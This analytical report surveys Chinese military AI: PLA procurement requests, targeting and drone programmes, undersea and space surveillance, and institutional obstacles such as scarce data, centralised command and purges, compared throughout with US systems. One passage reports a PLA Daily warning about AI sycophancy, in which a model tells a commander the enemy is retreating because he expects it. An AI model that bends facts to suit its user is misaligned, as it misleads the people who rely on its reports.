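The public has learned far more about the American dispute than about any Chinese one. Judge Lin's order quotes private emails between Amodei and Michael, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed a legal brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Chinese technology workers have publicly protested their hours, most famously in 2019, but no similar protest over military contracts is known. Procurement notices list some of what the PLA buys, but not how companies respond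 when officials ask for help.

The United States also keeps classified contracts and surveillance orders hidden for years. In its memo, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. If the September ruling stands, the next American company to object may decide it is safer to do so in private.

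## What the Chinese military is requesting, testing and fielding

The PLA has asked suppliers for AI to help with almost every stage of finding and attacking a target, and it has displayed many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The equipment outsiders have seen its units use is more ordinary, mainly reconnaissance drones that people supervise remotely.

It is easy to confuse three levels of evidence:

- Requested: the PLA has published a notice asking suppliers for the system.
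- Demonstrated: the PLA or a manufacturer has shown the system in a test, exercise, parade or air show. A live test is much better evidence than a parade.
- In service: a unit uses the system in its ordinary work.

A new weapon may reach a parade without any public request.

### Georgetown's study of 9,000 requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the fullest account of what the PLA requests. The Georgetown researchers collected more than 9,000 unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out the AI-related ones, as in Georgetown's study of award notices, then read a large share of them and checked the Chinese originals.

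The paper covers command, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It contains little about drones because the researchers left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later papers.

Many of the requests gave the supplier only three to six months from signing the contract, which is enough time to adapt an existing model or build a prototype, but not to develop a new aircraft. Most of the budgets were also small, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They think the PLA is trying out many ideas and doesn't expect each one to succeed. This seems right for the public requests, but those requests reveal little about AI in missiles or fighters, which the PLA would probably order from state arms makers in secret. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups.

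The researchers describe where they noticed effort was concentrated, but they chose not to count requests by technique or military task. Some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so the researchers thought counts could mislead. This is a reasonable choice, but it means nobody else can tell whether submarine detection made up 2 per cent of the requests or 20 per cent. The documents are no longer online and the paper doesn't cite individual ones, so readers mostly have to trust the researchers' impression.

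The total of 9,000 includes both formal tenders and early notices of what a unit intends to buy, so it may count some projects twice. It also includes some cyber and space projects that the researchers were not sure involved AI.

### From a sensor to a damage report

Suppose the PLA wants to destroy a missile launcher that an enemy has hidden under netting near an airfield. Software could help at five points, and PLA buyers requested something for each:

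1. Sensing. A camera or radar has to pick up the launcher. Some buyers wanted AI to remove background clutter from sensor returns, and one wanted help with "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel".
2. Fusing data. A satellite may detect metal where a drone picks up a radio signal. One buyer wanted "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", which would combine the two reports.
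3. Identifying the target. Software has to tell a launcher from a fuel truck. One request was for a target classifier that used a convolutional neural network, a standard kind of image-recognition model.
4. Advising the commander. One buyer wanted software to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" when a major event occurs. This is more general than advice on which missile to fire.
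5. Assessing damage. After the strike, someone has to check whether it worked. Buyers requested algorithms that measure structural damage from a drone's panoramic images.

Most of the targeting requests were about finding, locating and tracking targets, and only a few were about damage assessment. If this reflects a real weakness, the PLA could waste missiles on launchers it has already destroyed, or move on from ones that survived. But secret programmes may cover damage assessment.

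All five examples are only requests. Maven, the nearest American counterpart, covers most of the same steps in one system, and American staffs have used it in a war. There is no public evidence that a PLA staff has used anything comparable in operations. The PLA does use AI in training. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, summarizing a Foreign Affairs article by the same three researchers, reports that officers and soldiers use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behavior.

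Some PLA buyers also requested tools that would collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. The United States has pursued similar forecasting. In 2007, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding a system to forecast foreign crises. The Decoder therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it describes American systems as concentrating on planning and managing forces. Forecasting is one of the harder uses of AI to test because coups and wars are rare, whereas a target classifier makes thousands of guesses that someone can check.

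### Controlling 80 aircraft over 200 miles

One buyer wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). An operator dividing attention equally among 80 aircraft would have less than a second per minute for each. The aircraft would therefore have to fly themselves, keep apart and follow general orders such as "search this area". They would be autonomous in that sense, but they wouldn't necessarily choose what to attack.

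Distance is a separate problem. The radio signals that drones commonly use travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits their range. A ground controller with a 20-metre mast could reach an aircraft 320 kilometres away only if it flew above about 5,400 metres. Lower aircraft would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal, and an enemy who jammed the relay could cut off many of them at once. Probasco and colleagues found related requests for networks that pass data within swarms and for algorithms that resist jamming.

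The US and China can already fly many small drones together. The US military released 103 tiny drones from fighters in a 2016 test, and China's CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017. Neither test came close to the harder task of operating 80 useful combat aircraft spread over hundreds of kilometres while a capable enemy attacks them.

### Finding American ships and submarines

American submarines could do a great deal of damage to a Chinese fleet crossing to Taiwan, and the PLA has trouble finding them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted chapter 5 of its 2026 report to China's efforts to narrow this advantage. *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage* (Demarest, 2026) reports the commission's conclusion that China's "most immediate undersea priority" is finding American submarines rather than destroying them. The commission's chairman, Randy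 Schriver, told Demarest that the United States still has an edge but its "decisive advantage" is eroding.

This fits the PLA requests that Georgetown studied. Buyers wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on them and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted a lot of basic ocean data, including seabed maps, measurements of normal background noise and underwater temperature predictions.

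The temperature data matter because sound bends as it passes through water of different temperatures. A submarine below a sharp change in temperature, called a thermocline, can be hard to hear from a ship above it. If the PLA could predict where the thermocline lies, it would know how deep to put its microphones. One buyer wanted a global system to analyse underwater conditions from satellite readings of the sea's surface height and temperature.

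China already collects some of this information with civilian research ships. *China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance* (Macias, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the movements of more than 200 research vessels from many countries and found that Chinese ships spent an unusually large share of their time on the high seas near critical infrastructure such as undersea cables. Ship tracks can't show what the crews were measuring, but US Navy officials have testified that temperature, salinity and current data help the Chinese navy improve its sonar.

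AI could sort faint sounds faster than human listeners, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. False alarms are also a problem. If a network recorded a million sounds a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the navy would have to investigate 100 false contacts a day. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent.

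The United States has had listening networks on the seabed since the 1950s. China is building its own, an undersea "Great Wall" of sensors, according to *US Navy Warns China Closing Undersea Gap, Threatening Pacific Edge*, a news report on a March 2026 commission hearing. Two US admirals told the hearing that China was closing the gap. They have a professional interest in more money for submarines, but their claim was modest, since neither they nor the commission said that China had caught up. *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* (Peck, 2025) reports on Chinese experts who believe the American network has several weaknesses.

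Surface ships are easier to find, and the PLA's requests were for ways to sort them. Most merchant ships broadcast their position by radio, so software can learn the normal traffic in an area. A large radar contact that isn't broadcasting stands out and may be a warship. The PLA has the satellites and radars for this, but the public record doesn't show how well its software combines their data.

### Watching and attacking satellites

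American forces depend on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets, so satellites are among the weak points that PLA officers are supposed to look for under their doctrine. PLA buyers requested algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it and judge which way the satellite is pointing. They also wanted satellites in low orbits to watch those in higher ones. The Decoder mentions small robots meant to latch onto enemy satellites and disable them.

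The evidence for an emphasis on space is weaker than for submarines. In their summary, Probasco and colleagues say that the emphasis on countering American advantages was "especially apparent" at sea and in space. But they found few requests to apply AI to tracking objects in space, and the space-targeting requests were unusually short. In some of them, "algorithm" could mean ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" could mean an object under observation.

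China's tests are better evidence. In 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, and in 2022 its Shijian-21 spacecraft docked with a dead Chinese satellite and towed it out of the way. Such a spacecraft could probably also move a satellite without its owner's consent, as long as the satellite doesn't manoeuvre. The nearest American counterparts are the Space Force's inspection satellites, which have been in service for about a decade and watch other countries' satellites in high orbit.

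### Cyber operations, influence and surveillance

Many of the cyber requests were for routine work, such as spotting unusual network traffic. Others were for tools to test encryption or for more active defence, which can include luring intruders into a decoy system and tracing them. China's cyber units are clearly active, but the requests don't show how much of the units' work relies on AI.

For influence operations, PLA buyers wanted tools to make deepfakes, detect them and model how opinions spread online. One buyer wanted a searchable library of material for deepfakes in at least ten languages. Some of the tools were for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems for Tibet. US Special Operations Command has also looked for deepfake tools, as The Intercept reported in 2023.

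Many of the PLA's requests have little to do with fighting a war. One request for base security included more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for software to check soldiers' or other people's phones for signs of gambling. The PLA could probably start using such products sooner than targeting software, because companies already sell similar ones to the police.

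### Reconnaissance and strike drones

The best evidence of drones in service is for the WZ-7, a large reconnaissance aircraft that flies at up to 20,000 metres. In November 2026 state television showed one patrolling over Scarborough Shoal, which both China and the Philippines claim. Japanese aircraft have also tracked and photographed the WZ-7, according to *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

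The PLA also uses drones together. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes a state documentary in which two drones track a target and the armed GJ-3A takes over when they leave. Such drones probably fly planned routes automatically while people interpret their sensor data. Their American counterparts, such as the Navy's Triton and the Air Force's Reaper, work in much the same way, and American crews have far more experience using armed drones in combat.

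The GJ-11 is a more ambitious design, a stealthy flying wing that carries its weapons internally. One Chinese commentator estimates that it weighs more than 10 tonnes. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China released footage of the aircraft and announced its first live-fire strike. State media also described it working with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters.

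Two human operators carried out the GJ-11's training strike and hit the target with their first shot, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). One Chinese expert said that the GJ-11 had "likely" achieved combat capability, and a week later another commentator said that the hit proved it had. The first was more careful, because a single hit in training shows that the aircraft can release a weapon accurately, but not that it could survive against modern air defences or that the PLA has many GJ-11s.

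In October the naval version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026). Experts quoted in Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone's takeoff* (2026) stressed the automation that helps it land. A computer can correct for the deck's constant movement faster than a remote pilot can. But an aircraft that lands itself may still need a person to choose every target.

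*China just showed off rare footage of its GJ-11 stealth combat drone* (Udinmwen, 2026) compares the GJ-11 with the American X-47B. The X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, 13 years before the GJ-21's first ship landing, but the US Navy dropped the project and chose to develop an unarmed refuelling drone instead. China is therefore now closer than the United States to having an armed stealth drone at sea.

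### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

A "loyal wingman" is a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, carrying extra missiles or scouting ahead where a pilot would be in danger. China showed aircraft intended for this role at its military parade in September 2025 and at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. The new types at Zhuhai included the GJ-12, shown in two versions. A commentator in Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026) described wingmen flying ahead of fighters to attack air defences.

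Three weeks earlier, the Chinese military expert Song Zhongping had described the state of the technology more cautiously in the same newspaper. He said that in the simpler kind of teamwork, a fighter crew directs a drone to scout or attack. In the more advanced kind, which he said was "not yet a reality", a drone with very capable AI fights beside the crew as a genuine wingman. His assessment is close to American analysts' judgement of Chinese autonomy in 2024.

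Other aircraft at the show were at an even earlier stage. A light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions appeared only as models, according to Fan and Liang (2026, *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*).

The American counterparts, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both first flew in 2025. American researchers also tested Song's second kind of autonomy in 2023, when AI flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. That was a controlled experiment, and neither country is known to have a combat unit of uncrewed wingmen.

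### Cheap strike drones and swarms

The aircraft maker AVIC showed two cheap, fast drones at Zhuhai that resemble Iran's Shahed. The CS-200 carries 50 kilograms and the CS-500 carries 100. According to *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, AVIC plans to build them using car-manufacturing methods. It designed the production lines for 10,000 drones a year, with a maximum of 100,000. If AVIC reached even the lower figure, one year's output would let the PLA launch 100 a day for more than three months. The production figures are for planned capacity, as reported in a state newspaper.

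CASC also displayed two cheap drones meant for mass production, the CH-1B for endurance and the CH-1C for speed, according to *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026). The American counterpart to all of these is the LUCAS, which American forces have already used against Iran.

The word "autonomous" can mean very different things for these drones:

- A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch. Nobody steers it, but it can't find a target that has moved.
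- A first-person-view drone, like the small ones on show at Zhuhai, normally has a pilot who watches its video. Displaying many of them together doesn't make them a swarm in the technical sense.
- In a true swarm, the drones share what they see and divide up the work. If they also select and attack targets without further human action, they are autonomous weapons.

PLA documents describe the development of drone swarms that could identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own, according to The Decoder. State media say that AVIC's new drones can operate in autonomous swarms, but there is no public evidence of a PLA unit using them that way. The US Replicator programme had a similar aim but fell well short of its target.

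### Ground robots and undersea vehicles

NORINCO showed a squad of four-legged "robot wolves" at Zhuhai. They share one chassis and can carry sensors, robotic arms, rifles or rocket launchers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026). In another display, people directed humanoid robots, which then directed robot dogs. It isn't clear why the humanoids are needed, since a soldier could send orders to the dogs directly by radio.

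For a ground robot, autonomy usually means that it can keep its balance, follow a route and avoid obstacles. This is hard on rubble, but it is a separate problem from distinguishing soldiers from civilians. The PLA has requested robot dogs for surveillance. American air bases have used unarmed ones on patrol, and American forces have tested armed ones. In 2025 the US Army cancelled a programme for larger robotic combat vehicles. Neither country seems to have a clear lead.

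Undersea vehicles need more independence than any of these, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged vehicle may have to navigate for days without instructions. China displayed undersea drones at the 2025 parade, and Schriver says its navy is "breaking into" the field. China's smaller undersea drones are clearly in use. In 2020 an Indonesian fisherman caught an underwater glider that analysts identified as a Chinese model used to measure temperature and salinity.

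An underwater glider that measures the ocean is much simpler than a vehicle that hunts submarines, though its measurements help with the hunt. The US Navy has used gliders for years, but it first received its large undersea drone, the Orca, for testing in 2023, years behind schedule. China may find large undersea drones just as difficult to develop, and displaying them in a parade wouldn't reveal those difficulties.

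### What a parade or an air show can't prove

A parade shows that China can build the outside of a vehicle, roughly how big the vehicle is, and what China's leaders want foreigners to notice. Analysts can also estimate from an aircraft's shape how stealthy it might be. But a drone carried on a truck may not have working software or even an engine, and viewers can't tell whether the army owns a few of them or hundreds.

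An air show is somewhat better evidence, because some of the aircraft fly. But the PLA's aims at the Zhuhai air show were to display strength at home and abroad and to promote exports, according to Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell what an exhibit is for. Liang's *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (2026) describes two stealth drones that appeared there without names, one of which had been in the 2025 parade. Chinese observers guessed that they might be wingmen, scouts or practice targets.

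A foreign defence executive told Reuters that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". That assumption is sensible for an officer who has to plan for a bad case, but using it to estimate what the PLA has would count every prototype as a finished weapon. Sightings by foreign forces, repeated use by the same unit and exercises that go wrong in public would be better evidence than another display.

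### Chinese systems and their nearest American counterparts

| Class | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting software | Requested | Maven: in service, used in war |
| High-altitude reconnaissance drones | WZ-7: in service | Triton: in service |
| Stealth strike drones | GJ-11: live-fire test; GJ-21: first ship landing | X-47B: ship landing in 2013, then dropped |
| Wingman drones | GJ-12: displayed | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A: first flights in 2025 |
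| Cheap one-way strike drones | CS-200 and CS-500: displayed | LUCAS: in service, used in war |
| Swarms that choose their own targets | Requested | Under development |
| Armed robot dogs | Displayed | Tested |
| Large undersea drones | Displayed | Orca: delivered for testing in 2023 |

The table's Chinese column depends heavily on what the PLA chose to show. Some Chinese systems may therefore be further along than they appear in the table, especially software, which is easy to hide and not very interesting to display.

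## What stands between Chinese industry and an effective AI-equipped force

A brigade that receives 1,000 drones from a factory also needs software that recognises the right targets, radios that work with neighbouring units' equipment, trained operators and permission to shoot. Chinese experts have written about all of these problems and about others that money won't fix quickly.

Many of the technical problems appear in 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, which Sam Bresnick selected from 130 articles on military AI for a 2024 CSET review. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Bresnick treated recommendations as well as complaints as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese expert's career. This approach is reasonable, but it may mistake some routine calls for research for admissions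 of failure. The articles are now best read as a record of 2020 to 2022 and checked against newer evidence.

### Scarce combat data

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), QOSHE's reprint of a Foreign Affairs article by three Georgetown researchers, lists classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars among the data that military AI needs. The PLA lacks many such data sets. A Chinese carmaker can collect millions of street scenes from its customers' cars, but the PLA probably has no comparable data on American missile launchers under netting or on how American radars behave in a war.

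Experts in Bresnick's sample warned that exercises are less intense than combat, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that even real battle data would be hard to label, since nobody may know whether a burnt-out vehicle was a launcher or a decoy.

Newer evidence has barely changed this finding. Wang and colleagues found the same complaint in PLA journals from 2024 and 2025, especially about undersea operations and air combat. In August 2026, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA must gather huge amounts of combat data (reported in Сизов, 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*).

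PLA researchers propose generating synthetic data and adapting models with small samples. Synthetic images can show a launcher in any light and from any angle, but not a decoy their designer never thought of. The data shortage matters much less for staff work, because a general language model can summarise reports without training on combat data.

### Incompatible networks

According to the authors Bresnick read, data often stayed on the ship or aircraft that collected it because the PLA's links couldn't carry it to a processing centre in real time. Video was the worst problem. If one drone's video takes 5 megabits per second, 100 drones need 500, far more than most tactical radio networks can carry. The authors also complained that developers worked in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards for data or equipment.

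Better chips on the drones help with the first problem, because a drone that identifies a launcher itself can send a few words and a location instead of video. They don't help with the second, because the artillery battery's computer still has to be able to read the message.

The PLA has since reorganised the people responsible for networks. The Information Support Force dates from 2024, and in June 2025 a college became the force's university, with ten majors including big data and data links, as Wang and colleagues describe. This suggests the leadership takes the problem seriously. But Xi was still asking for work on the network information system in July 2026, so the problem probably isn't solved.

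### Testing and reliability

Chinese experts wrote between 2020 and 2022 that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. They also saw that testing parts separately wasn't enough. A drone that works alone may fail in a swarm, and nobody can test every situation a war might produce.

They described AI itself as "weak", meaning suited to narrow tasks with clear boundaries and unable to reason on its own. Large language models have made that description out of date, but concerns about reliability remain. PLA researchers now write about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and about "information cocoons", in which a system's suggestions stop its users from looking elsewhere.

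In June 2026 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend the facts to suit its user's biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). If a commander expects the enemy to retreat, the software could report that the enemy is retreating even when it isn't. This seems especially dangerous in an army whose junior officers already have reason not to contradict their superiors.

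### What else has changed since the 2024 review

Few of the articles in Bresnick's sample discussed semiconductors, because nearly all came out before the American chip controls of October 2022. Current articles probably discuss chips much more.

Most of the authors also thought the United States was ahead in military AI. American commanders still think it is, but by a smaller margin. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate in April 2026 that the American lead was "six months to 12 months at the most", according to The Washington Times (2026). He said the United States had better AI products and more computing power, while China had advantages in robotics. He was urging Congress to move faster, which gave him a reason to describe the lead as narrow.

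The apparent decline in Chinese concern about escalation may only reflect how Bresnick chose his articles. Most of the writers Bresnick studied worried that military AI could start or escalate a war, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in PLA writing from 2024 and 2025. Bresnick searched for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so his sample was bound to include people who worry about escalation.

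Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI for logistics, education and simulated training. They found no concrete examples of units using it to speed up combat decisions, only conceptual discussion.

### Trained people and no major war since 1979

The PLA has its own phrase, the "five incapables", for what its officers often struggle to do:

- judge a situation independently
- understand what their superiors intend
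- make their own operational decisions
- deploy their forces
- handle surprises

AI could help with some of these, for example by summarising a confusing situation. But an officer who can't judge the situation independently also can't tell when the summary is wrong. PLA writers have proposed standard AI courses and a library of example cases. One group suggested lending soldiers to large civilian construction projects that use AI, so they could practise working with it. These proposals don't show how many officers have had the training.

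The PLA also lacks combat experience. Its last major war was the invasion of Vietnam in 1979, which lasted about a month, and very few serving officers took part. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) argues that China's ability to turn its weapons into combat power "remains far from proven", and that the PLA's main job is to keep the party in power. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) argues that its main job is to fight wars. An army can have both jobs, and the more useful question here is whether inexperience would matter.

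The PLA's lack of combat experience would probably hurt it in a war, but the record of other armies is mixed. Iraq's army had fought Iran for eight years before an American-led coalition that had fought far less in recent years routed it in 1991. For AI, inexperience seems most serious in dynamic targeting, which means finding and attacking targets that nobody planned for in advance and then checking the result. Jones and colleagues list dynamic targeting among the PLA's likely wartime weaknesses, and it is also one of the main jobs the PLA wants AI to do.

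The PLA's wargames replace some combat experience, though FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that relying on AI-driven command as a substitute for it carries significant risks. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University have built a "virtual commander" that leads simulated forces. Officers can fight thousands of simulated battles this way, but the simulated enemy behaves only as its programmers expect.

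### Delegation and party control

Suppose a drone team finds a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. If its company, battalion and brigade must each approve the strike in turn, and each takes four minutes, permission arrives two minutes late. Software that recognises the launcher in one second instead of 30 makes almost no difference. To benefit from faster software, the PLA would have to let lower-ranking personnel decide.

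Under what Western armies call mission command, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate. PLA Daily has published at least four articles since July 2026 in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

In the article of 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute discussed Delta, the software that Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information. They wrote that time has become "a scarcer tactical resource than firepower", and explained that Ukrainian troops with prior authority can attack a target inside their assigned area without asking again.

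An article of 18 October went further and proposed a rule that would automatically widen a frontline unit's authority under a sudden threat and narrow it again afterwards. The article also argued that large, fixed headquarters are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting without one. But it said strategic and campaign-level operations should stay under central command.

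The Communist Party's role in command makes it difficult for the PLA to decide faster, even with AI. Political officers serve in PLA Army units from the company upwards and share responsibility with the commanders, according to the US Army paper *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (T2COM, 2025). In larger units, a party committee oversees major decisions. Faster software would not resolve a disagreement between a commander and a political officer over whether to attack.

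American analysts therefore doubt that the PLA will delegate much. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), summarising their RAND study *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, expect it to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. They describe three possible futures:

- The party trusts its officers and delegates fully. The PLA would decide faster and keep fighting after losing headquarters.
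- Senior leaders support delegation but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Some units would perform well, and others might exceed their authority in a crisis.
- Central control continues, and decisions stay slow.

Even in the first case, they think shared command and a habit of micromanagement could leave frontline units with only nominal autonomy. A few analysts are less sure. *China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation on how PLA command has evolved, challenges the common view that party control must make command rigid.

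The PLA Daily articles show that the leadership allows this debate, since the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission. The Delta article ran on a page about foreign militaries, so it doesn't commit the PLA to anything. But Delta's method may suit the party better than mission command in general. A senior officer can define the area and the permitted targets in advance, and software can record every strike, so junior officers would act faster without gaining much independence.

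### The case for using AI to centralise

Other analysts think AI could instead push the PLA toward more centralized command. Commanders have traditionally delegated partly because they couldn't see or process everything. If AI combines every sensor feed, a general in Nanjing can see what a captain on the coast sees, and software can suggest what the captain should do. Weak junior officers would then be less of a problem. QOSHE's reprint argues that Chinese leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and may use decision-support systems instead of relying on an inexperienced officer corps.

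PLA Daily consistently rejects the idea that AI can replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's articles from 2018 onwards and counted those saying that a human commander should make the final decision in AI-assisted operations. They rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles about AI rose 2.6-fold. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

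Lim's counts show the official position, but not what will happen in a command post. A commander who approves whatever the software suggests still formally has final authority. The counts also don't settle which commander should decide, since the newspaper's principle allows a general to overrule every captain.

Physical limits are a stronger objection to centralising. The general's view of the coast depends on links that American forces would try to jam and a headquarters they would try to destroy. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the US military, recommending that it look for uses of AI that support mission command.

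Central control would probably work best in the first hours of a war, against air bases and other fixed targets that planners had studied for years, and worst later, against moving targets and with damaged networks. The PLA could try to combine central control with letting officers decide for themselves, but officers who have never made their own decisions in peacetime may not start when they lose contact with their commanders.

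### The purges of generals and executives

Xi has been removing the people who would have to solve these problems. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals between 2022 and February 2026, and that another 65 were missing or possibly purged. The second figure is less certain because it relies on absences from important meetings, and one theater commander who went missing later reappeared.

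The campaign became visible in 2023, when Defence Minister Li Shangfu, a former head of weapons procurement, lost his post. It reached the top in January 2026 with investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two top commanders with substantial operational experience. In February, only 11 of 52 key posts had permanent holders, and acting officers filled another 23. The Rocket Force suffered most, losing all four of its past commanders.

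The arms industry lost leaders too. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body removed the chairmen of CASC and NORINCO and a deputy general manager of CASIC. In February 2025 the party expelled Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of AVIC.

Corruption is the usual official explanation for the purges. It fits the Rocket Force, where investigators examined procurement going back to 2015, better than it fits Zhang. Thomas Christensen, one of the experts in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, calls the charge against Zhang a "red herring", because everyone near the top of the PLA has taken, paid or tolerated bribes. PLA Daily also accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's authority.

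China Leadership Monitor favours a third explanation, that Xi mainly wanted a force readier to fight. The purge seems to have gone beyond old rivals, since 29 of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to full general since 2020 were among the confirmed or possible purges. He may have judged them corrupt, disloyal or too slow, and outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart.

### Whether the damage will last

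The clearest signs of damage are in complex exercises. In 2024 the PLA started large exercises around Taiwan within four days of the events that provoked them, but in 2025 it took 19 days to start the first and 12 to start the second. The first also looked hastily planned. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and none of the six involved several services. CSIS's experts acknowledge that politics could explain some of this, but the PLA had lost several of the people who plan such exercises.

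Replacing the purged officers will take years. Taylor Fravel points out that officers usually spend three to five years at one grade before promotion, and that the purges have removed more than a third of the candidates for theater-level commands. Christensen worries that the new generals will tell Xi only good news.

Lim applies that worry to AI. If a brigade reports that all 20 of its launchers work when only 12 do, planning software that relies on the report will assign missions to eight broken launchers. PLA Daily has discussed bad training data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that linked the purges to false data in military AI. The risk is greatest for software that uses readiness, supply and personnel reports, and lower for target-recognition models that learn from sensor data.

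There is also good evidence against lasting damage. Lin and colleagues found that routine operations continued and that Chinese military activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea increased in 2025. The PLA's Taiwan-facing command carried out a larger and better-planned exercise a week after it got a new leader in December 2025. Joel Wuthnow, also writing for CSIS, expects a few years of disruption and then a stronger PLA under younger, better-educated generals.

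Procurement seems to have recovered quickly, at least in quantity. State arms makers' revenue grew again in 2025. China added 50 intermediate-range DF-26 missiles that year, bringing the total to 550, according to the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, cited in The Washington Times. The number of public AI contracts in Georgetown's data also rose during the purge, possibly because small software purchases don't need a senior general's approval.

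But these figures don't measure quality, where corruption in procurement does much of its harm. Jones and colleagues warn of defective weapons, false maintenance records and fabricated training certificates. A missile with a bad part counts the same as a good one until it is fired. The purges may have removed some of the people who accepted such missiles, but China Leadership Monitor finds that the internal watchdogs meant to prevent corruption have broken down. If so, new officials will face much the same temptations.

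### American obstacles of the same kind

The United States shares more of these problems than its lead in using AI in combat might suggest. Bresnick noted that both militaries struggle with untrustworthy AI, poorly managed data and vulnerable networks. DroneXL points out that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate the US Army couldn't match Delta, the software that PLA writers admire. QOSHE's reprint calls for better training so that American operators know when an AI system is likely to fail. Slow acquisition makes all of these problems harder to solve.

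Mission command isn't long established throughout the American forces either. According to Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, the US Navy and Air Force formally adopted it only in recent years, after criticism that they centralised too much. It also demands well-trained units. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, lists the highest standards of readiness and proficiency as the first requirement for mission command.

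American leaders have also dismissed senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy in February 2025. Those dismissals could discourage honest advice too, but they have affected a much smaller share of the leadership. The larger difference is that Driscoll could publicly describe his own service's failure, while Chinese officers can write about bad data but can't publicly blame Xi's purges for it.

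### Learning from Ukraine and Iran

The PLA is studying other countries' wars. Besides the articles on Delta, its researchers have written about drone warfare and Russian jamming. Some change has reached infantry brigades, which are experimenting with ways to survive drone attacks, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

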